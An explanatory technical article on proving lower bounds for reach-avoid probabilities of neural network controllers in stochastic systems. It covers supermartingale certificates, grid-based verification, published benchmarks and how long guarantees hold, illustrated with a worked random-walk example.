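# Certified reach-avoid probabilities and horizons for neural network controllers on published benchmarks

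## What does a certified reach-avoid probability say, and how is it proved?

A reach-avoid probability is the chance that a controlled system reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one. For example, a drone might have to reach its delivery point without hitting an obstacle. Because of wind, sensor noise and other disturbances, engineers usually can't guarantee success on every attempt, so they ask how often the system succeeds.

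In many recent designs, the controller is a neural network. Reinforcement learning, which trains the network by trial and error against a reward, improves average performance but gives no guarantee about rare failures. Researchers in control theory and formal verification have developed methods that prove a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability for a particular network and a particular mathematical model of the system. This number is called a certified lower bound. One minus it is the failure bound, the largest failure probability that the proof leaves possible. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, presented what they describe as the first such method for general nonlinear systems over unlimited time, and obtained certified lower bounds between 90.4% and 93.3% on three small tasks. Much of the later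 work builds on their construction.

### The closed loop and the event

Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the system moves according to

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), ω(t)).

Here x(t) is the state, a list of numbers such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The neural controller, or policy, π maps the state to an action, such as a torque. The random disturbance ω(t) is drawn anew at each step from a fixed distribution. The function f and that distribution form the plant model, which represents the physical system. For a given π, each starting state has its own probability distribution over trajectories, because the disturbances are the only source of randomness.

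A reach-avoid task has three regions of the state space: an initial set X0, a target set T and an unsafe set U, where T and U do not overlap. A trajectory succeeds if it is in T at some step t and outside U at every step up to t. The reach-avoid probability from x0 is the probability that a trajectory starting at x0 succeeds, and a specification requires this probability to be at least p for every x0 in X0.

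A reach-avoid probability doesn't depend on what happens after the trajectory first reaches the target, so the system may later leave the target and crash. A trajectory that never enters either the target or the unsafe region also counts as a failure. A bound on the failure probability therefore covers both crashing before reaching the target and never arriving.

The definition can also include a horizon, the number of steps the guarantee covers. In *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026), the horizon H is either a whole number or infinity, while Žikelić and colleagues use an infinite horizon. For the same system, the finite-horizon probability is never higher than the infinite-horizon one, because runs that reach the target after the horizon count as failures.

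The example from here on is a random walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 5, which is small enough to work out by hand. The walk starts at 1, and at each step it moves down by one with probability 0.75 or up by one with probability 0.25. The target is 0 and the unsafe state is 5. The example has no neural network, but the bias towards 0 can be thought of as the effect of a controller.

Let h(x) be the probability of hitting 5 before 0 from state x. Then h(0) = 0, h(5) = 1, and in between h(x) = 0.75·h(x−1) + 0.25·h(x+1). Rearranging shows that each increment of h is three times the one before, so h(x) = (3^x − 1)/(3^5 − 1). From state 1, the failure probability is h(1) = 2/242, about 0.83%. The walk stays between 0 and 5 forever with probability zero, so the reach-avoid probability is 240/242, about 99.17%.

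### The true value, the proved bound and the simulated rate

One can write down the true reach-avoid probability for the walk model, but usually not for a neural controller on a continuous plant model. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, point out that even for simple linear systems with noise, the exact probability of staying safe is generally intractable. Published work therefore reports certified lower bounds and Monte Carlo estimates instead. A certified lower bound is a number proved to be no greater than the true value, and it may be far below it. A Monte Carlo estimate is the success rate over repeated random simulations, and it can fall above or below the true value. If a paper reports a certified 90% next to a simulated 99%, most of the gap is usually there because the proof is loose.

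Both numbers apply directly only to the plant model. If the model has the wrong friction coefficient, or if real gusts are stronger than its disturbance distribution allows, the certified bound may not hold for the aircraft.

### The four conditions

Žikelić and colleagues prove their bounds with a function V that assigns a real number to every state. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. It must be continuous, and it must satisfy four conditions for the given p (below 1):

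- Nonnegativity: V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- Initial: V(x) ≤ 1 at every state in X0.
- Safety: V(x) ≥ 1/(1−p) at every state in U.
- Expected decrease: there is a fixed ε > 0 such that, at every state outside the target where V(x) < 1/(1−p), the expected value of V one step later is at most V(x) − ε.

(Žikelić and colleagues also impose the last condition where V equals 1/(1−p) exactly. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, leave that case out, and the proof does not need it.)

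V is like a height. Every trajectory starts at height 1 or lower, and the unsafe set lies at 1/(1−p) or higher, which is 10 for p = 0.9 and 100 for p = 0.99. Under the controller, the trajectory descends on average, so to reach the unsafe set it has to climb by a factor of at least 1/(1−p) against this drift. The proof puts an upper bound on the probability of such a climb.

To begin the proof, fix a starting state and let λ = 1/(1−p). Define a random quantity X(t) that equals V(x(t)) until the trajectory reaches either the target or a state with V ≥ λ. From then on, X is 0 if the trajectory reached the target first and λ if it reached V ≥ λ first.

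This X is a nonnegative supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Once X has stopped moving, this holds because its value stays constant. Before that, the expected decrease condition bounds the expected next value of V by V(x(t)) − ε. The expected next value of X is no larger, since X replaces V by 0 on the target and by λ wherever V is above λ, and neither replacement can raise the value.

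Before the process stops, X decreases by at least ε in expectation at every step. Since X starts at 1 or below and never goes below 0, the expected number of steps before stopping is at most 1/ε, so the process stops with probability 1. On the walk, V(x) = x falls by 0.5 per step on average, so the expected duration is at most two steps. The true mean is 1.92.

What remains is the chance that X ends at λ and not at 0. Stop the process when it first reaches λ, or at step n if that comes earlier. For a supermartingale the expected value at that moment is at most E[X(0)]. The value is at least λ in the runs that got there and at least 0 in all the others, so λ times the probability of getting there by step n is at most E[X(0)]. Letting n grow gives

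P(sup X ≥ λ) ≤ E[X(0)]/λ.

The initial condition gives E[X(0)] ≤ 1, and 1/λ = 1 − p, so at most a fraction 1 − p of the trajectories ever reach height λ. The rest end at 0, so they touched the target before reaching height λ. Since the whole unsafe set lies at λ or above, they also touched the target before the unsafe set. The reach-avoid probability is therefore at least p. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this family of arguments to Ville's inequality, an old result on supermartingales.

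As Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, the strict decrease ε serves only to force the system to reach the target. With ε = 0 and no target set, the same inequality still bounds the probability of entering U, and V is then a stochastic barrier function. A controller that held the system motionless at a safe starting state would pass a barrier test without ever reaching a target.

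Cao and colleagues state that the theorem also requires the plant model to keep the state inside the region on which V is defined, whatever the disturbance. If Gaussian noise is simply added to the state, no bounded region meets this condition, because the noise always has some probability of pushing the state outside. Badings and colleagues therefore assume that the disturbance takes values in a bounded set, and Žikelić and colleagues use triangular noise in their two-dimensional linear system.

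### One controller, several bounds

The function V(x) = x satisfies all four conditions on the walk. It equals 1 at the start and 5 at the unsafe state, so 1/(1−p) = 5 and the failure probability is at most 20%. This bound is correct, but it is about 24 times the true failure probability, 0.83%.

A steeper function gives a better bound. With V(x) = 2.9^(x−1), the expected next value is V(x) multiplied by 0.75/2.9 + 0.25·2.9 = 0.9836, so V still falls in expectation. At state 5, V is 2.9^4, about 70.7, so the failure bound is 1/70.7, or 1.4%. At base 3 the multiplier is exactly 1 and V no longer falls in expectation, so no function of this form can give a bound below 1/81, about 1.23%. The bound is loose partly because these functions still have a value of about a third at the target, where the proof could use zero.

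The function (3^x − 1)/2 removes that waste. It is 0 at the target, 1 at the start and 121 at the unsafe state, and 1/121 is the exact failure probability. But it is not a RASM, because at every state between the target and the unsafe state its expected next value equals its present value, so no ε > 0 satisfies the decrease condition. Adding a small multiple of x and rescaling gives a RASM, V(x) = ((3^x − 1)/2 + δx)/(1 + δ) with δ > 0. Its expected decrease is at least 0.5δ/(1 + δ) per step, and its failure bound tends to 1/121 as δ shrinks to 0.

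| Function V | V at the start | V at the unsafe state | Smallest expected decrease | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2.9^(x−1) | 1 | 70.7 | 0.016 | 1.41% |
| ((3^x − 1)/2 + 0.01x)/1.01 | 1 | 119.9 | 0.005 | 0.834% |
| exact value, for comparison | | | | 0.826% |

The walk and its odds are the same in every row, so a poor bound can come from the certificate rather than the controller. A reader who sees only a certified 80% for a neural controller cannot tell whether the controller fails one time in five or one time in a hundred.

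The same goes for a search that finds no certificate at all. If a condition is only sufficient, a failed search may mean that the specification is violated or just that no suitable function was found, as Xue (2026) notes in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*. Some types of condition cannot give a good bound even when the true probability is high. Suppose the walk stepped back up to 1 after reaching 0 and went on. It would then eventually hit 5 with probability 1. Any method that relies on permanent safety to prove arrival would have to return a bound of zero, though 99.17% of the runs would still reach 0 before 5. Cao and colleagues describe this defect in a condition that combines a barrier function with a separate arrival function, using an example with Gaussian disturbances and a bounded safe set.

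*Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives a condition without such a gap by relaxing the equation for the exact reach-avoid probability to inequalities. As Cao and colleagues restate it, the condition requires a function v that is at least p on the initial set, at most 1 on the target, at most 0 outside the safe set, and never above its own expected next value in between. Such a v exists if and only if the reach-avoid probability is at least p. On the walk, v(x) = 1 − h(x) meets the condition with equality and proves the exact probability, 240/242. This proof also needs a separate assumption that the system leaves the region between target and unsafe set with probability 1, which the RASM's ε establishes as part of the proof.

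Xue goes further for a related condition, again not the RASM itself, and shows that a continuous certificate exists, as does a polynomial one, if the true probability strictly exceeds the threshold from every initial state. This result requires bounded sets and noise that spreads out the next state, so that it has little chance of landing in any region of tiny volume. For polynomial plant models, Xue also gives a search procedure that is complete in principle. Nothing comparable is available for neural certificates, where the search uses gradient descent and may miss a certificate that exists.

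### Checking a neural certificate

For realistic systems, V is a neural network and the states form a continuum, so nobody can test the conditions state by state. The method that Chatterjee and colleagues survey alternates between a learner, which trains V and can also adjust the controller, and a verifier, which tries to prove the conditions. The verifier returns any states where the conditions fail, and the learner trains again on them. The loop ends when the verifier finds a proof or when it times out and outputs "unknown".

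The verifier divides the state space into a grid of small cells and checks a stricter form of the expected decrease condition only at the grid points. If every state lies within distance τ of a grid point, the required decrease at each grid point is τK, where K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1). Here L_V, L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the outputs of V, f and π can change with their inputs. The difference between V and its expected next value changes by at most τK between a state and its nearest grid point, so a pass at the grid points implies the condition everywhere. There is no formula for the mean of a network's output over random inputs, so the verifier bounds the expectation from above. It cuts the disturbance space into pieces, finds an upper limit for V on each piece and takes a weighted sum of these limits. Every approximation is conservative, so a certificate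 that passes satisfies the full definition of a RASM.

High probabilities are hard to certify because V must be steep, and a steeper V needs a finer grid. Badings and colleagues observe that V has to climb from at most 1 on the initial set to at least 1/(1−p) on the unsafe set, so L_V is at least (1/(1−p) − 1) divided by the distance between the two sets. At a distance of 4, as in the walk, the slope must be at least about 25 for p = 0.99 and about 250,000 for p = 0.999999. They therefore train the logarithm of V instead. A logarithmic RASM, or logRASM, is at most 0 on the initial set and at least ln(1/(1−p)) on the unsafe set, and its exponential is an ordinary RASM. For p = 0.999999 the required slope drops to about 3.5. On the walk, 2.9^(x−1) becomes a straight line with slope 1.06.

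### Computing backwards over cells

The other main method needs no function V. It fixes a horizon and works backward from the last step. On the walk, the chance of success with no steps left is 1 at state 0 and 0 elsewhere. With k + 1 steps left, the chance at x is 0.75 times the chance at x − 1 plus 0.25 times the chance at x + 1, both with k steps left. From state 1, the chance of success is 75% within one step, 89.1% within three, 94.3% within five and 98.0% within ten, and it approaches 99.17% as the horizon grows.

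The recursion is exact for a finite list of states. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so one divides it into cells and stores a single number per cell. The simple choice is to let one point represent its whole cell, as in the grid approximation that *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (2015) outlines. This gives an approximation that could be too high or too low. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) warns that a controller may not achieve on the original model the probability computed for it on the grid, and that the design has to allow for the difference.

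Laurenti and Lahijanian describe a recursion that yields a proof because it uses the worst point in every cell at every step. To make this computable, the recursion replaces the exact probability of moving from one cell to another with an interval that contains it for every point in the starting cell, then uses the worst combination of probabilities within these intervals.

In the walk, the certified bound depends heavily on cell size. If states 1 and 2 share one cell and states 3 and 4 share another, the certified value is 0 over any horizon. This is because no single step reaches the target from state 2, the worst state in the lower cell, and the recursion can assume state 2 at every step. If only states 3 and 4 share a cell, the ten-step bound from state 1 is 92.3%, against an exact probability of 98.0%. With one state per cell, the bound is exact.

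Laurenti and Lahijanian measured the same effect on a one-dimensional system that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to its state at each step. The task was to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps from a start between −0.25 and 0.25. There was no target to reach, so these are safety probabilities, not reach-avoid probabilities. The true probability is 0.9884. Cells of width 0.1 gave a bound of 0.751, and cells of width 0.02 gave 0.975. Finite-horizon stochastic barrier functions, which allow V to rise by a fixed amount per step, gave at most 0.8386, and polynomials of degree 16 did no better than degree 12. A small neural network used as the barrier function gave 0.802. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bounds from the worst-point recursion approach the true value as the cells shrink, but they find no such general guarantee for this kind of barrier. However, the number of cells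 grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the recursion has to visit every cell at every step.

### What failure-free simulations establish

Simulation can also give a weaker type of guarantee. A system with failure probability q completes n independent runs without failure with probability (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n. So if n runs produce no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. This bound is 0.6% for 500 runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million failure-free runs.

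This guarantee is statistical, so it can be wrong by chance. The walk has a failure probability of 0.83%, so 500 runs contain about four failures on average, but with probability 1.6% they contain none. An experimenter who saw no failures would report an upper limit of 0.6%, which is false. The 95% confidence level allows such errors in up to one experiment in twenty. The certified 0.834% in the table above does not depend on sampled runs, so it cannot be wrong in this way.

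Sampling can nevertheless match a weak certificate with few runs. The proof with V(x) = x bounds the failure probability at 20%, and 14 runs without a failure support the same bound at 95% confidence. Even then, the RASM's bound holds for every state in the initial set, including the worst one, whereas a bound from simulated runs holds only for the starting states sampled. Simulated runs also need a cut-off time, which a RASM does not, so if a system can stay outside both the target and the unsafe set for a long time, they measure only success within the cut-off. Trials on the physical machine have one advantage over any certificate, because their 3/n limit applies to the machine itself, under the conditions of the trials, rather than to a plant model.

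## Which systems serve as benchmarks, and why are they so small?

Most certified bounds for neural controllers are for a few plant models that researchers reuse across papers. Žikelić and colleagues used three, each with two state variables: a linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task in the plane. Badings and colleagues kept all three and added a harder layout of the linear system, plus two models with three state variables and one with four.

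### The recurring models

The linear system does not model a particular machine. At each step, its first variable changes by 0.045 times the second, the second shrinks by 10%, and a single action affects both. The pendulum comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of reinforcement-learning exercises, with noise added. Its state is the angle from upright and the angular velocity. Every run starts within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of upright, so the task is to balance the pendulum, not swing it up. In collision avoidance, an agent moves through a square with one obstacle at the top edge and one at the bottom.

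The triple integrator extends the linear system to three variables. The planar robot has two position coordinates and a speed, and must cross a room with four blocked areas. Drone4D is a point mass that the controller accelerates directly. Its state has two positions and two velocities, whereas a full quadrotor model has twelve state variables. Drone4D includes a little drag and a sideways force that varies with position, but not tilt or rotors.

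All the systems use triangular noise scaled by a small factor. Before scaling, its density is 1 − |x| between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. In the table, "±" before a set means the set together with its reflection through the origin. For Drone4D, the boxes refer to the two positions. Every controller has hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the last column gives the number of hidden layers.

| Benchmark | State, action variables | Initial set | Target set | Unsafe set | Largest noise per step | Time step | Hidden layers |
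|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2, 1 | ±([0.2, 0.25] × [−0.1, 0.1]) | [−0.2, 0.2]² | ±([1.4, 1.5] × [0, 1.5]) | 0.01 and 0.005 | not stated | 2 or 3 |
| Linear system, hard layout | 2, 1 | ±([1.3, 1.4] × [−0.1, 0.1]) | [−0.2, 0.2]² | ±([0.7, 0.9] × [−0.2, 0.2]) | 0.01 and 0.005 | not stated | 3 |
| Pendulum | 2, 1 | [−0.3, 0.3]² | [−0.2, 0.2]² | ±([0.6, 0.7] × [0, 0.7]) | 0.01 (angle), 0.02 (velocity) | 0.05 | 2 or 3 |
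| Collision avoidance | 2, 2 | ±([0.9, 1] × [−0.6, 0.6]) | [−0.2, 0.2]² | ±([−0.3, 0.3] × [0.7, 1]) | 0.05 on each axis | not stated | 2 or 3 |
| Triple integrator | 3, 1 | ±([0.2, 0.25]² × [−0.1, 0.1]) | [−0.2, 0.2]³ | ±([0.9, 1]² × [0, 1]) | 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005 | not stated | 3 |
| Planar robot | 3, 2 | [0.4, 0.6] × [−0.8, −0.6], speed within 0.1 of zero | [−1, −0.6] × [0.6, 1], any speed | [−1, −0.8] × [−1, 0]; [−0.1, 1] × [0.8, 1]; [0.8, 1] × [0, 0.8]; [−0.4, 0] × [−0.4, 0.1] | 0.01 on each position | 0.2 | 3 |
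| Drone4D | 4, 2 | [−0.45, −0.35]², velocities in [−0.1, 0.1] and [0.25, 0.35] | [0.3, 0.5]², any velocity | [0.2, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.3]; [0, 0.2] × [−0.5, 0.1]; [−0.5, 0] × [0.3, 0.4] | 0.01 on each velocity | 0.5 | 2 |

Badings and colleagues print the last Drone4D interval backwards, as 0.4 to 0.3, so the interval in the table is a guess at what they meant. The two papers print different equations for collision avoidance. In the later one, an obstacle overrides the controller only within a distance of 0.3. The earlier formula, taken literally, leaves the controller about a ninth of its strength at the centre of the square, where a constant push of four times that strength drives the agent towards the lower obstacle. The earlier formula is probably a misprint, since no controller could do well under it.

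The layouts are easier than the names suggest. In the linear system, the initial set touches the target. From any start on the right-hand side, the constant action −0.15 takes the system into the target in one step for any noise. The first variable lands between 0.118 and 0.197 and the second between −0.17 and 0.02. The action +0.15 does the same on the left. The triple integrator also needs only one step, with an action of −0.205 on the right. A good controller therefore reaches a probability of exactly 1 on both systems. If a paper certifies 93% on the linear system, the missing 7% comes from the trained network or the proof, not the task. In the pendulum task, the target lies inside the initial set and covers 44% of it, so runs from those states succeed before the controller acts. From the rest, gravity changes the angular velocity by at most about 0.22 per step, while full torque can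 change it by several units.

The hard layout puts an obstacle between start and target, but the obstacle is only 0.2 wide along the first variable, and a full-strength action moves that variable by 0.45. Success depends only on the state at whole steps, so a trajectory may jump over the obstacle and still count as safe.

### Why two to four state variables

Both the certificate check and the backward recursion have to cover the state space with cells. With n state variables and m cells along each axis, that requires m^n cells. The second and third columns below assume m = 200 and a computer that checks ten million cells per second.

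| State variables | Cells at 200 per axis | Checking time | Cells if the safety margin stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 0.004 seconds | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8 million | 0.8 seconds | 27 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion | 160 seconds | 26 billion |
| 6 | 6.4 × 10^13 | 74 days | 4.7 × 10^16 |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 13 trillion years | 8.9 × 10^36 |

The last column is included because 200 cells per axis give less precision in higher dimensions. The required decrease τK depends on the distance τ between a grid point and the states around it. Badings and colleagues measure that distance by summing the differences along all n axes, so a cell can be at most 2τ/n wide. For a region of width 2 and τ = 0.01, this requires 200 cells per axis in two dimensions, the starting grid for collision avoidance, but 600 in six. The six-dimensional check then takes about 148 years instead of 74 days.

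Each check also takes more than one evaluation of the network, because the verifier bounds V separately on each piece of the noise range. There are usually 144 pieces for two noise variables, and 576 for collision avoidance. If the rate of ten million per second counts single pieces rather than whole checks, even the 74 days become 29 years at 144 pieces per check.

The controller's size matters much less. A network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 128 neurons and one output has about 33,500 parameters. Making it larger slows down each check, but can add cells only indirectly, if the bound on its Lipschitz constant gets worse.

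Badings and colleagues limited the computation for their larger models by starting from coarser grids, with τ = 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.04 in three and 0.06 in four. By the formula for cell width, that gives about 420,000 cells for the three-dimensional models and 1.3 million for Drone4D. A coarser grid raises the required decrease τK, which quickly becomes a problem. For the pendulum at a certified probability of 99.9999%, the Lipschitz bounds averaged about 120 for the certificate and 0.47 for the controller, and the bound for the plant model is 8.4. In the simplest version of their formula, K is 120 × 8.4 × (1 + 0.47), or roughly 1,480. With τ = 0.01, the logarithmic certificate would have to drop by 14.8 in a single step, although it only needs to rise by 13.8 between the initial and the unsafe set.

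The verifier therefore has to shrink its cells, but only where the strict test fails at a grid point and the underlying condition holds there. It splits these cells by a factor of up to ten per axis in two dimensions, four in three dimensions and two in four. If the condition itself fails, a finer grid cannot help. With this refinement, Badings and colleagues could certify Drone4D within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs with different random seeds.

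The backward recursion also needs a transition probability for each pair of cells. There are up to 1.6 billion pairs for 40,000 cells and 2.6 × 10^18 for the four-dimensional grid, though with small noise nearly all the probabilities are close to zero. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) use a recursion of this kind in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* and acknowledge that it does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning environments.

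### What the proofs take as given

Verification requires the function f, a Lipschitz constant for it and the exact distribution of the noise. For a real machine, engineers have to estimate all three. Wicker and colleagues learn the plant model from data as a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. The spread of that distribution expresses how uncertain the model is. Their bound holds for the particular distribution that training produced.

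Their model also draws new weights at every time step. A real machine has fixed properties that the engineer does not know, so its modelling errors persist. Suppose an unknown drift is either +0.1 or −0.1 per step. If the drift is fixed, the system is 2.5 units off course after 25 steps. If the model redraws the sign at each step, the errors mostly cancel and the typical displacement is 0.5 units. A bound computed with redrawn weights can therefore be too optimistic about the real machine.

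The proofs also assume that the controller receives the exact state x, since the action is π(x). They don't cover a controller that works from a camera image or a noisy position estimate unless the plant model includes the measurement error.

The proofs of Badings and colleagues also require bounded noise. The one-step solution of the linear system depends on the bound, because with Gaussian noise no controller could be certain of landing in the target. If the real noise is Gaussian and the plant model cuts it off at three standard deviations, the real noise falls outside the modelled range with probability 0.27% on each step, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.9973^50, or 12.6%. A certified 99.9999% for the model then supports a bound of only about 87.4% for the system with Gaussian noise. With two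 independent noise variables, as in most of the benchmarks, the chance of leaving the modelled range rises to 23.7%.

Cutting the noise at six standard deviations nearly removes the problem, because the uncovered part is then about 2 × 10^−9 per step, or 10^−7 over 50 steps. But it leaves a wider range of noise to divide into pieces, which makes the check slower or looser. These figures also assume that the noise is Gaussian that far into the tails, which few engineers could confirm from data on wind gusts.

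Over an unlimited horizon, some draw will eventually fall outside any cut-off, but the run may end first. A run under a RASM stops within 1/ε steps on average, so the chance of an uncovered draw before it stops is at most q/ε, where q is the uncovered probability per step. For ε = 0.001, that chance is at most 2 × 10^−6 with a cut-off at six standard deviations. With a cut-off at three, the bound is 2.7, which guarantees nothing because it is above 1.

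Some methods allow unbounded noise. Žikelić and colleagues can bound the expected value of V for such noise if its components are independent, by replacing each component with its cumulative probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. The state must still stay inside a bounded region, and the pendulum equations in Badings and colleagues do not ensure this. Full torque can take the angular velocity from 0 to 5 in one step, while the region ends at 0.7, so the trained controller must avoid such actions. Wicker and colleagues allow Gaussian noise without this difficulty, because their recursion covers a fixed number of steps and counts every state outside the safe and target sets as a failure.

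### When the dynamics change in one place

If the plant model is wrong only in a known part of the state space, some of the guarantee can still hold. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates exactly how much, without assuming anything about the new behaviour there. Let I be the certificate's lowest value in that region, and p the original certified probability. The certificate still proves the smaller of p and 1 − 1/I if I is at least 1, and proves nothing if I is below 1.

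This is because the changed region can be treated like an unsafe set. By the same inequality as for the RASM, the certificate's value along a trajectory reaches I with probability at most 1/I, and the old dynamics apply until it does. No larger value is possible with the same certificate, because the new dynamics might hold the system still, and then the expected decrease condition fails wherever the certificate is below the required level.

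On the random walk from the previous section, the certificate 2.9^(x−1) proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 98.6% from state 1. If the behaviour at state 4 becomes unknown, I is 24.4 and the guarantee falls to 95.9%. If the behaviour at state 3 becomes unknown instead, I is 8.4 and the guarantee falls to 88.1%. The true chance of reaching state 3 before the target is 7.7%, so the best possible guarantee in that case is 92.3%. If the behaviour at the starting state becomes unknown, the guarantee falls to zero.

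Lutz and colleagues illustrate the formula with a two-dimensional model of a robot in a warehouse of nine rooms. The original certificate guarantees a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.88 for the trip from room 4 to room 5. When the floor in room 2 becomes unpredictable, the guarantee falls to 0.70, even though room 2 isn't on the way, because training did not require the certificate to stay high in a room the robot rarely visits.

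They then tested 63 cases, pairing each of nine trips with a change in each of seven rooms, with five random seeds per case. Two of the nine trips had a tight certificate, one that already reached the required level in every room except the starting and target rooms. For these, the surviving guarantee averaged 0.65 (standard deviation 0.35), against 0.53 from training a new certificate from scratch with the changed room declared unsafe. The wide spread is expected, since by the formula a tight certificate loses nothing if the change is in an uninvolved room and everything if it covers the starting states. Training from scratch took about 15 minutes per case on average, and the formula was roughly a thousand times faster. For the other seven trips, retraining from the old certificate gave better guarantees than the formula but required much more computation.

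The method works better when the robot has several routes. In the warehouse, the trip from room 0 to room 8 consists of shorter trips, each with its own controller and certificate, and the guarantee for a route is the product of the probabilities for its shorter trips. After the change in room 2, the original route through that room has no guarantee, but a detour through rooms 3, 4 and 7 still has a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34. Averaged over all seven rooms, the guarantee for the best remaining route was 0.38. Retraining from the old certificates gave 0.42, and training from scratch gave 0.20.

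The formula applies only if the dynamics outside the changed region stay exactly the same. A heavier payload or a worn motor changes the dynamics everywhere, so the changed region would be the whole state space. Because that includes the starting states, where the certificate is at most 1, the guarantee would be lost entirely.

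## For how long do the guarantees hold?

Published guarantees cover three different spans of time. Some hold for a fixed number of steps, and many of these concern only avoidance of the unsafe set. Guarantees from a reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) have no time limit, but they end when the trajectory first reaches the target. A few certificates also bound the probability that the system ever leaves the target again.

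### What happens after the guarantee ends

To see what can go wrong after arrival, suppose the random walk steps back up to 1 every time it reaches 0, like a robot that returns for its next job. The reach-avoid probability from state 1 is still 99.17% over unlimited time, because it covers only the first trip. But each trip fails with probability 1/121, so the walk takes 121 trips on average to hit the unsafe state. Each trip takes 1.92 steps on average and each return takes one, so the mean time to the first failure is about 352 steps, or about 18 seconds at the pendulum benchmark's time step of 0.05 seconds.

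A guarantee over a fixed number of steps can't simply be repeated to cover a longer run. If a proof shows that a system stays safe for ten steps with probability 99%, it doesn't guarantee 98% over twenty steps, because the proof covers only runs that start in the initial set, and after ten steps the state may be anywhere in the safe set.

However, one can turn a RASM's guarantee, which has no time limit, into one with a deadline. Under a RASM with expected decrease ε, a run stops within 1/ε steps on average, so the chance that it is still going after N steps is at most 1/(εN). The probability of success within N steps is therefore at least p − 1/(εN). For p = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, this bound is negative at 1,000 steps, so it guarantees nothing. At 72,000 steps, which is one hour at 0.05 seconds per step, it is 97.6%.

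For a system that never stops, whether any guarantee is possible depends on the type of noise. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) notes that with unbounded noise the probability of eventually entering the unsafe region is 1. If the safe set is bounded and the noise is Gaussian, the state has at least some minimum chance of leaving at each step, so over unlimited time it is certain to leave. Guarantees for such systems must therefore end at a fixed step or when the state reaches the target.

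### The cost of each extra step

The usual tool for a fixed number of steps is a stochastic barrier function that may rise a little. This function B has to satisfy four conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(x) ≤ η at every state in the initial set.
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every state in the unsafe set.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x) + β.

The number η bounds the barrier at the start, and β bounds its expected growth per step. To get a guarantee over N steps, add the growth still to come and define M(k) = B(x(k)) + β(N − k), with B frozen once the trajectory enters the unsafe set. In each step B rises by at most β in expectation, while the second term falls by exactly β. M is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale. It starts at η + βN or less, and it is at least 1 whenever the trajectory has entered the unsafe set. By the inequality used for the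 RASM,

P(unsafe within N steps) ≤ η + βN.

With η = β = 0.001, the probability of staying safe is at least 98.9% over 10 steps and 49.9% over 500. At 1,000 steps the bound on the failure probability is 1.001, so there is no guarantee. Certifying 99% safety for an hour (72,000 steps) would require β below 1.4 × 10^−7, even if η were zero.

The bound falls linearly with the number of steps, whereas the true probability usually falls more slowly. A system that fails with probability 0.001 at every step survives 1,000 steps 36.8% of the time, but the bound with β = 0.001 is zero by then.

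The certified probability also depends on the choice of barrier. For the walk that keeps returning to 1, the function (3^x − 1)/242 is a valid barrier. Its expected value stays constant from states 1 to 4 but rises by 1/121 each time the walk steps up from 0. So β and η are both 1/121, and the certified probability reaches zero at 120 steps. A better barrier spreads the growth evenly across these states. Let m(x) be the average number of steps from x until the walk hits 5, which is 353 from state 0, and set B(x) = 1 − m(x)/353. Now β and η are both 1/353, and the certified probability at 120 steps is 65.7%, compared with a true probability of 71.4%.

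### Neural barriers over ten steps

Mathiesen and colleagues trained neural networks as barrier functions and tested them on three systems with Gaussian noise, each over ten steps. The barrier networks have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They are the only networks involved, so none of the systems has a neural controller.

The neural barrier certified a 99.997% probability of staying safe on a two-variable linear model of a population of juveniles and adults, and 99.2% on a two-variable polynomial system. It certified 87.0% on a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed and has two position coordinates and a heading. Mathiesen and colleagues also searched for polynomial barriers with sum-of-squares optimisation, which writes each condition as a sum of squared polynomials so that a convex solver can handle it. The best polynomial reached 99.976% on the linear system and 68.1% on the polynomial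 one. On the car, the search either returned zero or ran out of memory. Training and checking the neural barrier took a few hours per system, while the polynomials took minutes on the linear system.

The proof certifies 87.0% for the car, but the true probability is 100% because the car cannot leave the square in ten steps. It starts from a single point, 0.95 from the nearest side, and moves 0.1 per step at a constant steering angle, with noise affecting only its heading. The first step runs parallel to the nearest side, so the car can get at most 0.9 closer to that side in ten steps. A longer test would have been harder, since ten steps take the car around only a sixth of its circle.

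### Neural models of the whole loop

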